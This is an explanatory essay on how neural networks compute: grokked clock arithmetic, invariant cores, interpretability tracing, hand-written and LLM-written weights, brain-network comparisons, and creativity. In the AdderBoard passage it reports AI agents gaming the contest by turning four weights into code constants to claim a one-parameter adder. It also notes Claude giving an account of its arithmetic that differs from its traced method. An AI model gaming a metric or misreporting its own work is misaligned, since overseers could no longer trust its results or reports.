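Researchers need the right mathematics to find a network's method, though. Networks also grok modular multiplication, and because many frequencies were active, earlier researchers had concluded that these networks used a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this conclusion to the choice of analysis. Multiplying powers of a number means adding their exponents. On an 11-hour clock, for example, 8 is 2³ and 5 is 2⁴, so 8 × 5 is 2⁷, or 128, which leaves 7 after removing the elevens. When the researcher reorders the numbers by their exponents, the network's weights show the same rotations as before.

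### The same core in different weights

The mechanism found in one trained network might be an accident of that training run. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tested this by training several networks on the same task from different random seeds. At each position in a text, a transformer layer holds a list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with one dimension per number. Schiffman searched that space for the few directions that were both active and influential. He called them an algorithmic core if removing them reduced the network's accuracy to chance and keeping only them preserved its original accuracy.

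Schiffman began with three small networks that predicted sequences of four symbols, in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Their weights had almost nothing in common. Each network held 64 numbers at a position, but a core of three dimensions was enough for the task. The three cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, but their contents had a correlation of about 0.99. When Schiffman calculated how each core changed from one symbol to the next, he recovered the main mathematical properties of the process that generated the sequences.

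Three more networks learned addition on a 53-hour clock and grokked it after about 800 passes through the data. At each stage of training, Schiffman fitted the operation that "add 1" performed inside the core. Before the networks grokked addition, this operation both turned and shrank the points. When they grokked it, the operation became a set of pure rotations. This is stronger evidence than a search for a circle would give, because his method didn't assume rotations. The three networks learned the same kind of algorithm but used different speeds of rotation.

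Further training made the networks less like anything an engineer would write. The cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the networks approached the maximum of 26 distinct speeds, although one is enough in principle. Schiffman attributes this to weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights that is supposed to keep networks simple. One weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while four weights of 0.25 have the same total effect and add only 0.25. Spreading a computation over every available circle therefore lowers the penalty, but it also makes it harder for a person to see what the computation needs.

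Schiffman then examined six language models, from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion. In each, a single direction determined whether the model continued with a singular or a plural verb, although different companies had trained the models on different data. Reversing the direction swapped "is" and "are" throughout the text the model produced. But the direction only encodes whether the subject is plural, and doesn't explain how the model identified the subject.

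The results suggest that a task can constrain the algorithm quite tightly even when chance sets the individual weights. But in the grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, different seeds led to different rules.

### Reading large models

Most of the complete explanations are of small networks that do simple tasks. Large models are harder to read because they spread each concept over many neurons, and one neuron can help represent several unrelated concepts. This overlap is called superposition.

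Anthropic's most detailed attempt in 2025 to read a trained network was *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues. They replaced parts of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable approximation and traced how its internal features led to particular answers. For 36 + 59, one path computed the approximate sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. So a model's description of its own method may just repeat explanations it learned from people.

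The tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each trace explained only one prompt, so the traces fall far short of explaining everything the model can do. Gurnee and colleagues made a broader claim in July 2026 in *Verbalizable representions form a global workspace in language models*. In the theory of consciousness that the title refers to, a global workspace makes information available to many separate processes. Finding such a workspace would show where the model shares information between processes, but researchers would still have to find out what the processes do with it.

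Engineers can also train a network to be easier to read. *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*, an article in the German technology magazine t3n, describes an experimental OpenAI model with far fewer connections between neurons than usual, so that each concept stays in a smaller part of the network. Leo Gao of OpenAI thought it was at most as capable as GPT-1, the company's model from 2018, so readability came with a large loss of capability, at least in that first version.

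### Knowledge and programs entered by hand

Cyc, the best-known attempt to write down common sense, used a formal language rather than network weights. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984, and its staff spent decades entering millions of everyday facts and rules that a computer could reason with. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to continue learning by reading on its own, but people had to keep adding to it.

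Engineers can write a shorter body of knowledge into a neural network exactly. RASP, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a programming language whose instructions match the operations of a transformer. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformer weights. For example, a program can compute, at each letter in a sequence, what share of the letters so far are x. One instruction marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. A second has an attention head average the marks so far, weighting them equally. For the letters x, a, x, x, the outputs are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4.

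Every weight in a transformer compiled from a program has a known purpose, so researchers can use compiled transformers to check methods for reading a network's weights against a known answer. But someone must have the program before they can compile it.

### The smallest network that can add

Researchers have written network weights by hand to perform ordinary addition, and have also studied how trained networks do it. *Understanding addition in transformers* found that a trained one-layer transformer handled the digits in parallel, with different methods for the first, middle and last digits of the answer. In AdderBoard, a public contest run by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, entrants try to make the smallest transformer that can add.

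An entry must add two 10-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy on 10,000 random pairs. It has to be a transformer that produces the answer one digit at a time, and the code around it may not do any of the arithmetic. Entrants can train the weights with a general-purpose method or set them by hand. The score is the number of adjustable parameters, and a parameter that the network uses in several places counts once.

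The leaderboard for small adders began when Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding tools to train the smallest network they could that adds numbers. Claude Code's network had 6,080 parameters and OpenAI Codex's had 1,644. By April 2026, the smallest trained network on the leaderboard had 62 parameters and the smallest hand-coded one had 10. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) had reported a smaller trained network in March, with 57 parameters and no errors in 10,010 tests.

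The trained adder also grokked. It first learned to get most individual digits right but almost no whole sums, and then its accuracy on whole sums rose sharply. Carrying is the difficult part, because in a sum like 9,999,999,999 + 1 a carry has to pass through every digit, and random pairs of numbers rarely produce such a long chain. Zarechnev therefore filled the early training data with sums that needed carries. With a larger version of the network, about one in ten seeds succeeded before this change, and all three seeds he tried succeeded after it.

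He reached 57 parameters by reading the trained networks as he went. One version placed the ten digits on an ellipse, but training had made its two axes almost equal, with a ratio of 1.005, so he replaced it with a circle and saved a parameter. Another version had a row of weights that were all close to zero, so he removed it. Some restrictions that ruined a larger network worked in a smaller one, and he couldn't plan the sequence of changes in advance. The result counts as "trained" under the contest's rules, but much of its structure came from a person studying patterns that training had produced and fixing them in place.

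Zarechnev compared his trained adder with hand-coded ones of 36 to 40 parameters and estimated that having to learn the solution takes 1.43 times as many parameters. Compared with the 10-parameter entry, the factor is 5.7. Training can only find weights it can reach through small improvements, whereas a person can set a sharp threshold directly.

The parameter count for hand-designed networks fell again in October 2026, when an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 5.5 designed a transformer with 5 parameters that got all 10,010 test sums right. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, gave the agent the contest's rules, and it produced the design in 8 minutes for $1.05. The earlier records were 10 parameters under strict counting and a disputed 6. The agent's network has one attention layer with two heads, which find the matching digits of the two numbers, and it works out each carry from the digits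 it has already written.

In the next session, agents reported an adder with a single parameter. They had turned four of the weights into constants in the code, so the counter missed them. Ganesan restored the count to 5. Even the corrected count leaves out much of the design, including fixed position codes and the layout of the network. The gap between 5 parameters and 57 is therefore good evidence that training uses more parameters than addition needs, but it doesn't show that five numbers contain everything needed to add.

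### Weights written by language models

People can write an adder's weights by hand because they understand addition. In November 2026, several groups asked how much further language models could take this approach. In weight-space programming, a general-purpose language model reads or writes another network's weights without gradient descent. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) traces the term to a blog post of 2 November by Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote networks that played simple games better than networks trained by reinforcement learning for 100 million steps.

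In Takehi's most widely reported result, Astra changed 131,072 of the roughly 800 million weights in a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. According to a Russian news report, *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), Qwen had kept repeating itself, and 93% of its answers ran into the length limit before the edit, compared with 33.1% afterwards. The edit fixed a fault that had kept Qwen from using the mathematical ability it already had, and added no new ability. The same approach produced no significant improvement in a model that rarely got stuck in loops.

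Astra may not have understood the weights it was changing. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out that an editor that can run the network may find a useful change by searching for one. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested such edits on six tasks. They worked as well as fine-tuning, but the benefit didn't carry over to reworded prompts.

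Ok and Lee (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, had three language models write whole networks to answer four-option school science questions. The language models were given ten labelled questions and could not use gradient descent. In one version they filled in the weights of an existing architecture, and in another they could also design the architecture. All three designed one quite unlike a transformer.

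They built a table of facts. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 4,288 short statements, such as that hollow bones make birds light so they can fly, and a script turned each one into a row of numbers. To score an option, the network looks for rows that match both the question and the option:

support from a row = (match with the question) × (match with the option)

One test question asked which adaptation helps a bird fly. The row about hollow bones gave that option a support of 70, while the best rows for larger feet, bigger eyes and longer beaks gave between 13 and 22. Further rules handle things like negation, but scoring each option by its best row alone lowered overall accuracy only slightly, from 50.8% to 49.1%.

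| Model | Labelled questions | Weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best small network trained from scratch | 3,358 | 3.34 million | 32.7% |
| Two-layer transformers written by Claude | 10 | 0.08 to 3.96 million | 36.1% |
| Gemma 3 270M, pretrained and fine-tuned | 3,358 | 268 million | 39.2% |
| Claude's fact table, first version | 10 | 0.94 million | 50.8% |
| Claude's fact table, fifth version | 10 | 3.35 million | 54.4% |
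| Qwen3.5-0.8B, pretrained and fine-tuned | 3,358 | 752 million | 82.1% |

The table of facts beat every network that started from random weights, and even one small pretrained model. Ok and Lee acknowledge that better pretrained models are far more accurate. They found that an ordinary keyword search through Claude's sentences scored 47.0%, so most of the first version's accuracy came from having the right sentences.

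The fact table's great advantage is that people can read it. They can trace a wrong answer to a particular row, and deleting a row changes about one answer in 3,530. In one of the written transformers, deleting a single line changed 38% of the answers, because the script that built the transformer then reshuffled nearly every weight. The table is close to what Lenat wanted from Cyc, and Claude produced the first version for $29. But Claude had learned the science by training on text, so the table is not a success for design over training.

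### Short algorithms and masses of detail

So far, writing weights by hand has worked best when the algorithm is short and known, and training has worked best when the task requires a lot of detail. The clearest examples are addition and the pretrained models in the table, respectively. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) offers a harder test because it uses the same network for both methods.

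He used 20 families of unpublished puzzle games, played on a coloured grid, so that no model could have seen solutions to them. Language models received each game's source code, without the levels he kept for testing, and had to write a player. When they wrote the weights of a fixed network with 57,289 parameters, the best model's networks succeeded in 56% of attempts on new levels. Networks of the same design that learned their weights from the practice levels succeeded in at most 11%. The trained networks also depended more on the games' appearance. Changing the colours and shapes lowered their success rate by 34 to 79 percentage points, even on the levels they had practised, and lowered that of the written networks by no more than 8.

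The two sides had different information, which weakens what looks like a clear win for writing. The writers could read the rules, while the learners saw only 15 to 30 starting positions for each family. When Lehmann trained the network on the test levels as well, it could learn to play them, so it had enough capacity. The comparison shows how valuable it is to be told the rules, which is the "known" half of the pattern, but it is much weaker evidence about training as a method.

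The four strongest writers did even better when they wrote ordinary Python programs, which solved 97 to 100%. They also did better when they could design their own networks, which worked much like ordinary programs. In these networks, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and most of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. When Lehmann gave the best writer's designs random weights and trained them, they solved 1%. A network that is easy to write can therefore be nearly impossible to train, and there was little reason to write networks for these games. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) likewise found that models could write a game strategy as code before they could write it as weights.

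Pictures are harder to handle this way, because a single pixel has no meaning that a writer can name. Ok and Lee asked Claude to write networks that sort small photographs into ten classes directly from the pixels. The networks got 21 to 28% right, where guessing gets 10%. The tasks differ, but this is about as well as Nielsen's darkness rule did on handwritten digits, even though Claude was one of the strongest language models of 2026. When a pretrained vision network first turned the photographs into recognisable visual features, a written table classified 96.1% correctly, but nearly all of that accuracy is due to the vision network.

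More effort doesn't seem to close this kind of gap quickly. Going from the first fact table to the fifth raised accuracy by 3.6 points and increased the total cost from $29 to $144. On a broader test of knowledge, the science tables did no better than chance. Each new subject would need its own facts, and somebody would have to be able to state them.

The modular multiplication networks complicate the pattern, since their algorithm is short, yet training found it before researchers could describe it. Training can therefore find a compact method that nobody has thought of, as well as learn masses of detail, although it may spread the method over far more weights than necessary. Writing weights by hand requires already knowing the algorithm, and a short algorithm helps mainly by making that more likely.

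People can also combine the two approaches. LeCun and his colleagues wrote the architecture of their digit reader and trained the rest, and Zarechnev alternated between writing and training. Written weights can also be a good starting point for training. Ok and Lee started gradient descent from a written network that sorted news articles, and with 100 labelled examples it reached up to 84.7%, compared with at most 63.6% from random weights. In Lehmann's games, however, the first step of a standard reinforcement-learning method destroyed most of what the writers had built.

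Thinking probably contains both kinds of task. Byrnes divides it in this way, into a learning algorithm that people write and content that the machine learns. The cases here support leaving the content to learning, as "The Bitter Lesson" also recommends. They can't show that people could write the learning algorithm, because everyone who wrote an adder already knew how to add, and nobody yet knows how to write the algorithm by which a person learns.

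## Whether trained networks and brains reach the same solutions

Training might find something like the human learning algorithm without anyone writing it, just as it led networks to use rotations for modular addition. To check this, researchers need a standard for what counts as the same solution. A machine can match people's performance by getting the same results, or also match their process by getting those results in a similar way.

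The evolutionary argument requires only that engineers match the performance of evolved cognition, by any method. But "the cognition that evolution produced" could also mean the process behind that performance, which a neuroscientist wants a model of the brain to reproduce. Process matters indirectly even to someone who only wants results, because nobody can test a system on every problem, and two systems that have given the same answers on every test so far may differ on the next one.

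Very simple networks can give the same output for every input and still differ inside. Suppose the network that converts yards to feet has two weights in a row, so it multiplies the yards by the first weight and the result by the second.

| First weight | Second weight | Middle value for 2 yards | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

The middle value is the network's internal representation of the distance. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed larger networks of this kind mathematically and showed that two networks can compute similar functions with different internal representations.

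### Edge detectors and grid cells

Some of the best evidence that networks and brains converge comes from vision. Many cells in the visual cortex of mammals each respond to an edge at one angle in one part of the scene. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to describe patches of natural photographs with only a few units active at a time, and its units came to respond to edges in much the same way as these cells. Image classifiers also usually develop edge detectors in their first layer without anyone specifying them.

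The likely reason is that natural scenes are full of edges, so a few edges describe a patch compactly. Brains and networks process the same images and arrive at a similar first step, much as separate animal lineages evolved similar traits. The agreement is real, but it concerns the earliest stage of vision, where the input allows few good solutions.

Navigation looked like a more impressive case. Grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, a part of the mammalian brain, fire whenever the animal stands at a corner of an imaginary triangular grid on the floor. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained a network to do path integration, which means working out one's position from one's own speed and direction, as a person does when crossing a dark room. They reported that grid-like units emerged in "a generic network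 trained to path integrate". Other groups made similar claims. If they were right, the task itself leads both brains and networks to the same solution.

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete tested this by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received velocities in a simulated square arena 2.2 metres wide and had to report its position. Most learned to do so with an error under 10 centimetres. Fewer than 10% of those had even one unit that passed the threshold for a possible grid cell. The researchers concentrated their search around settings already known to produce grid cells, so the share among all reasonable settings is probably lower.

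Whether grid cells appeared depended on the format in which the network was trained to output its position. Networks trained to output ordinary coordinates, or a distance and an angle, never developed them. Earlier researchers had instead used a set of output units modelled on the brain's place cells, which fire when the animal is in particular places. Schaeffer and colleagues found that simple bumps of activity around each place didn't produce grid cells either. The targets that worked had a peak at one spot and a trough in a ring around it, a shape that favours patterns repeating at a fixed distance. The width the programmer chose for that shape determined the spacing of the grid. A width of 12 centimetres worked well, but widths of 11 or 13 produced grid cells much less often.

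Real place cells respond less uniformly. Many fire in several places, and those places vary in size. When the researchers gave their target units these features, the networks estimated position just as accurately but developed no grid cells. Animals also have several groups of grid cells, with spacings that differ by a factor of about 1.4 from one group to the next, whereas each network that developed grid cells had only one spacing.

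The defenders of the original claim replied that their theory already explained when grid cells appear, and released new code in which simple bumps did produce grids. In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), the critics examined that code and found that it used a different architecture and randomly switched off half of the relevant units during training. The grids were square rather than triangular, and they vanished when the critics switched off fewer units or changed the training method, although the networks still navigated accurately. The defenders had also reported that bump widths from 11 to 13 centimetres all produced grids. The critics repeated their own test with widths from 8 to 20 centimetres, using networks as large as the defenders', and again found that small changes in width mattered.

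Whichever side has the better theory of grid cells, thousands of networks navigated well without them, so path integration alone doesn't require the brain's solution. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that grid cells also serve other needs, such as encoding a very large number of positions and correcting errors. *Actionable Neural Representations* (2022), which they called promising, derives grid cells from a small set of constraints. A network might well develop grid cells if engineers could identify enough of the brain's constraints and build them in.

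### What a brain-likeness score measures

Researchers often use a method called neural regression to compare a whole network with a brain, rather than look for one type of cell. They record how an animal's neurons respond in many situations, put the network in the same situations, and predict each neuron's activity from a weighted sum of the activity of the network's units. They fit the weights to some of the data and use the rest to measure how well the predictions correlate with the recordings.

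In 2021 Nayebi and colleagues compared navigation networks with recordings from the mouse entorhinal cortex. Their best networks predicted the activity of a mouse's cells almost as well as other mice's cells did. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks of the same design had few grid cells, and that each network had only one grid spacing.

They suggest that a network can score well because its activity is varied, which gives the regression more patterns to mix. Their measure of variety is the participation ratio. It uses the amount of variation, λ, in each independent direction of a network's activity:

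participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² ÷ (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If four directions vary equally, each with a λ of 1, the ratio is 16 ÷ 4, or 4. If one direction has a λ of 10 and the other three have 1, the ratio is 169 ÷ 103, or about 1.6, because most of the variation is in one direction. Networks with higher ratios had higher published brain scores. Schaeffer and colleagues warned that this correlation wasn't yet strong evidence, but two other groups then found the same relationship, one in monkey vision and the other in human hearing.

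So a high score shows that the network contains the information needed to predict the neurons' activity, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It doesn't show that the network has the same kinds of cell or carries out the same steps. Training a network on exactly the objective that shaped the brain wouldn't guarantee the same solution either, because several solutions might satisfy that objective, and gradient descent might find a different one.

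### Whether separately trained models agree

Agreement among artificial networks could be a sign that there is one best way to represent the world, which brains might share. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The title refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are imperfect copies of ideal forms. Their evidence included the finding that larger vision and language models agreed more about which things are similar than smaller ones did, despite having trained on different kinds of data.

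One way to measure this is to count shared neighbours. A researcher gives 1,000 photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model, then lists the ten items that each model places closest to a given item. If the two lists share four items, the overlap is 40%, compared with about 1% by chance. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that these scores can rise simply because models get bigger. Researchers usually compare many pairs of layers and report the best match, and a deeper model offers more pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that an unrelated pair of layers reaches some impressive score 1% of the time. Two 6-layer models have 36 pairs, and two 12-layer models have 144. If the pairs were independent, the chance that at least one reached the score would be:

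1 − 0.99³⁶ = 30%

1 − 0.99¹⁴⁴ = 76%

Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects by comparing the real score with scores computed after shuffling the items, which leaves only accidental agreement. Most of the convergence in the overall arrangement disappeared. Models still tended to place the same items near each other, even when one was a vision model and the other a language model, but the distances between those items no longer matched.

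Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Plato to Aristotle* that applying the correction to the best score over all layers can itself remove the apparent convergence, so they still consider global convergence an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures that survived the correction differ from those that didn't in scale and also in what they compare, since one kind compares which items are neighbours and the other compares distances.

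Agreement about neighbours is still a substantial finding, since a language model has never seen the photographs, but it does not establish a shared process. Two people can both place wolves near dogs without having learned about them or reasoning about them in the same way. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models, and prefers the more modest reading that models learn similar statistics from whatever generated their data. Much of the data for current models is text that people wrote or photographs they took, so some of the agreement may come from human choices about what to record.

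If brains share the representation too, then whatever makes models agree with each other should also make them resemble brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies this reasoning to brain scans and examines whether a model's size, competence and training are associated with a closer match to the scans. A positive relationship would fit the hypothesis, but it would also fit Schaeffer's explanation if larger and better models have more varied activity. A test that relies on regression would have to rule out that explanation.

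### Two networks that draw the same skull

Comparing a network with a brain is difficult because they differ in so many ways at once. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two artificial networks that gave the same outputs, one produced by a kind of selective breeding and the other by gradient descent.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by computing the colour of each point from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. Visitors saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program made the next 15 by mutating and combining the parents' networks. Mutations could change weights or add neurons and connections. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to continue from. Nobody set an overall target, and one line of descent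 led to a picture of a skull.

These networks are unusually easy to inspect. The picture a network draws shows its output for every possible input, so two networks that draw the same picture behave identically. Plotting a single neuron's activity at every point gives another picture, which shows what that neuron contributes.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same arrangement of neurons random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the skull. Gradient descent had got stuck in all three attempts on the original, irregular arrangement, but with the layered one it produced a skull that looked identical to the bred one.

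The bred network was orderly inside. Left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and persisted through later ones, and different neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 of its neurons computed something new, while the rest passed values along. The trained network had no such symmetry until its last layer. It assembled the two halves of the skull separately, from patchy, fine detail that mostly looked nothing like a skull.

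The difference mattered when the researchers changed individual weights. In the bred skull network, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In a bred network that drew an apple, changing one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the trained networks mostly smeared the picture and broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the bred networks' representations "unified" and "factored" because they encode each regularity once and keep independent features separate. They call the trained networks' representations "fractured" and "entangled", and compare them to code copied and pasted throughout a project.

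They checked whether the order was present in the trained network but spread across combinations of neurons. The patterns along each layer's main directions of variation were only slightly tidier, and varying the weights along random directions still produced distortions. Networks with a more standard type of neuron were also disorderly.

The experiment doesn't isolate the difference between evolution and gradient descent, so it doesn't show that evolution finds better representations. In 2011, Woolley and Stanley used Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm to try to reproduce finished Picbreeder pictures, without people choosing along the way. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the originals, which suggests that the problem comes from aiming at a fixed target. Among the skull picture's ancestors, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before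 anything looked like a skull, and the later pictures inherited it.

People also chose which networks to breed, and people like symmetrical things. Kumar and colleagues compare the early discovery of symmetry to its appearance in flatworms, which had many symmetrical descendants. But natural selection had no people choosing pictures that looked promising. The bred networks are therefore evidence about open-ended search guided by human taste, but only weak evidence about what evolution did to brains.

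Kumar and colleagues also examined only three pictures, a skull, a butterfly and an apple, which Picbreeder's users had already made notable. A network that has to copy one fixed picture gains nothing by treating symmetry as a general rule, but a language model is trained on millions of sums, and a general method for adding would help with all of them.

They cite inconsistent answers as evidence that large models have the same fault. GPT-3 could add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but it counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals in all three trials. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. They acknowledge that it may have learned one method for adding everything, or may just have covered more cases. A few odd errors aren't enough to tell which, and the networks that grokked clock addition are a counterexample to any claim that gradient descent always leaves a patchwork. Freeborn (2026)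 takes a similar middle position in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*. He thinks training usually produces a patchwork first, with little pressure to unify it once predictions are good, although unification can happen.

Later experiments weaken the case that gradient descent is the cause. In *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues trained one network to reconstruct another's internal activity from a compressed version. They rewarded the other network for being easy to reconstruct as well as for being accurate. With this change, a network trained by gradient descent drew the butterfly using much more regular patterns. On division with a 97-hour clock, networks learned the general method in about a twelfth of the training steps they needed with weight decay alone.

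In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested whether tidy representations help with further learning. They repeatedly retrained networks to change part of what the networks had learned, such as one half of a symmetrical curve, and then to restore it. In a network built by hand so that one weight set the slope of both halves, the half left out of this retraining mostly stayed correct. Networks trained from scratch forgot much more of it. The advantage held only for changes that fitted how the network organised the curve, and a large enough jump broke even the tidy networks. Both studies share authors with Kumar's, so independent groups still need to repeat them.

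These results imply that how a network was produced matters to its performance. The two skull networks behave identically until someone trains them on something else, and learning new things is a large part of human intelligence.

### What a child hears and what a model reads

People also learn language from far fewer words than language models do. A child needs under 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023). Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, according to its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, that is 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many.

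The comparison is unfair to both sides. The model learns many languages, programming and a great deal of specialist knowledge, which no child does. The child also sees and handles things, and talks to people who answer, none of which appears in a word count. (Sight can't explain the whole difference, since blind children learn to talk.)

The BabyLM Challenge made a fairer comparison by limiting entrants to about as much text as a child encounters. The winning design did better on the contest's language tests than models trained on trillions of words. Much of the text used to train large models therefore seems unnecessary for grammar and basic language understanding, although the tests covered only a small part of what a 13-year-old can do with language. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models may form poor representations because they train on arithmetic and calculus at the same time, whereas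 children learn things in order. Many BabyLM entrants tried putting the training text in a helpful order, mostly without success. Kumar and colleagues had doubted that reordering the data would be enough.

A common defence of the models is that evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, and that this search should count as part of the child's training. Karpathy's example of the zebra foal and Zador's "supervised evolution" both support this. The opposing argument is that anything evolution contributes has to fit in the genome, which holds at most 750 megabytes and contains no vocabulary, so a child still has to learn every word from other people.

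Whether to count evolution depends on the question. An estimate of what it takes to produce intelligence from nothing should include evolution for both the child and the model, because evolved people wrote the model's training text and designed its architecture. An estimate of how much data a learner needs once its learning procedure exists should leave evolution out of the child's total, just as a model's token count leaves out decades of AI research. By that second measure, the child needs far less data than the model.

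Engineers face the second question, since they don't have to start from nothing. Evolution's head start explains the gap and also indicates how much they lack. Those 750 megabytes contain the instructions for a learner that needs under 100 million words.

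## Theories of creativity and whether it can be engineered

Children learn to talk from people who already know how, but people also have ideas that nobody taught them. Several writers think this ability will be the hardest part of human thought for engineers to reproduce, or that training won't reproduce it at all.

Psychologists usually call an idea creative if it is new and valuable. "New" here means new to the person who has it, so Isaac Newton's calculus was creative even if Gottfried Leibniz invented it first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), some philosophers have proposed further conditions: that the idea must be surprising, that its creator must not have copied it or followed an exact plan, and that the creator must be an agent, someone who can take credit or blame. On this last view, a snowflake can be new and beautiful but isn't creative,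 because no agent made it.

### Lovelace's objection

The best-known doubt about creative machines is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage had designed, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". She said it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

Turing replied to Lovelace in the same 1950 paper that proposed the child machine. If she meant that a machine can never do anything really new, he argued, the same may be true of people, because nobody can be certain that their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught. She may instead have meant that a machine can never surprise us, but Turing said machines often surprised him, largely because he hadn't worked out carefully enough what they would do. He expected critics to answer that the surprise came from his own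 mind and was no credit to the machine, and he replied that the same is true when a person or a book surprises us. He thought the idea that machines can't surprise us rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. Chess players, for example, know all the rules but still don't know whether White can force a win.

Lovelace was thinking of programs in which a person had written every step. Nobody programmed Nielsen's digit reader to treat a particular shape as a 9. Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, likewise describes current language models as learning from experience "without resorting to preprogramming". Engineers still specify how a system learns and what it aims for, but the result may not be what they had in mind. In 1994 Karl Sims set out to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored each one by its average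 speed over the ground for ten seconds. Some of the best scorers evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over instead of walking.

A trained machine still follows its instructions exactly, as a defender of Lovelace can point out, but this shows that the machine originates nothing only if whoever wrote the instructions already had the idea. A better objection for language models is that their ideas came from the training text. That may be true of some answers and not others, and researchers can search the training text for the idea. People also get many of their ideas from what they read, as Turing's remark about teachers implies.

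The objection can also be about credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that agency might be the last obstacle to a creative machine, because we still praise or blame programmers for what their programs do. By that standard, natural selection wasn't creative either, although it produced creative agents. But whether a machine could have an idea is a separate question from who deserves credit for it.

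### Combining, exploring and transforming

In an essay for the magazine of the Institute of Art and Ideas, the British philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden describes three ways new ideas come about and considers what a computer would need for each.

In combinational creativity, a person puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as Niels Bohr did when he compared an atom to the solar system. A program can easily generate combinations. With 10,000 concepts, it has about 50 million pairs to try. Nearly all are worthless, so the program also needs a way to recognise the few worth keeping. Boden wrote that nobody had clear criteria for this and that she didn't expect any soon. Language models have since weakened her point, because a network can't predict text well without learning which ideas go together, and nobody has to write the criteria down.

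Exploratory creativity stays within the rules of an existing style. When Charles Dickens put seven adjectives in front of "sinner" to describe Scrooge, he did something English grammar had always allowed. A program needs the rules of a style in an exact form to explore it this way. Boden's example is JAPE, a program that makes riddles from eight templates and calls a depressed train a "low-comotive". A network can also pick up the rules of a style by training on examples.

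Transformational creativity changes the rules. The composer Arnold Schoenberg dropped the requirement that a piece begin and end in the same key, and wrote music that the old rules had made impossible. To do the same, a program must be able to change its own rules and then judge the results. Genetic algorithms can already make random changes to a program's rules. Boden thought judging was the harder part. A computer can measure how well a new engine design performs, but in art a person usually has to choose, as the visitors to Picbreeder did.

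Training is less help in judging transformed work, because a network that learned its standards from existing music will tend to mark down music that breaks them. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks AI still can't form a genuinely new concept. *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* (Albergotti, 2026) describes Hassabis's "Einstein test" of whether a model with only the evidence available to Einstein could rediscover relativity. Albergotti's answer for today's models is "probably not". A team could run the test on a model trained only on text from before 1905, though far less text survives from that period.

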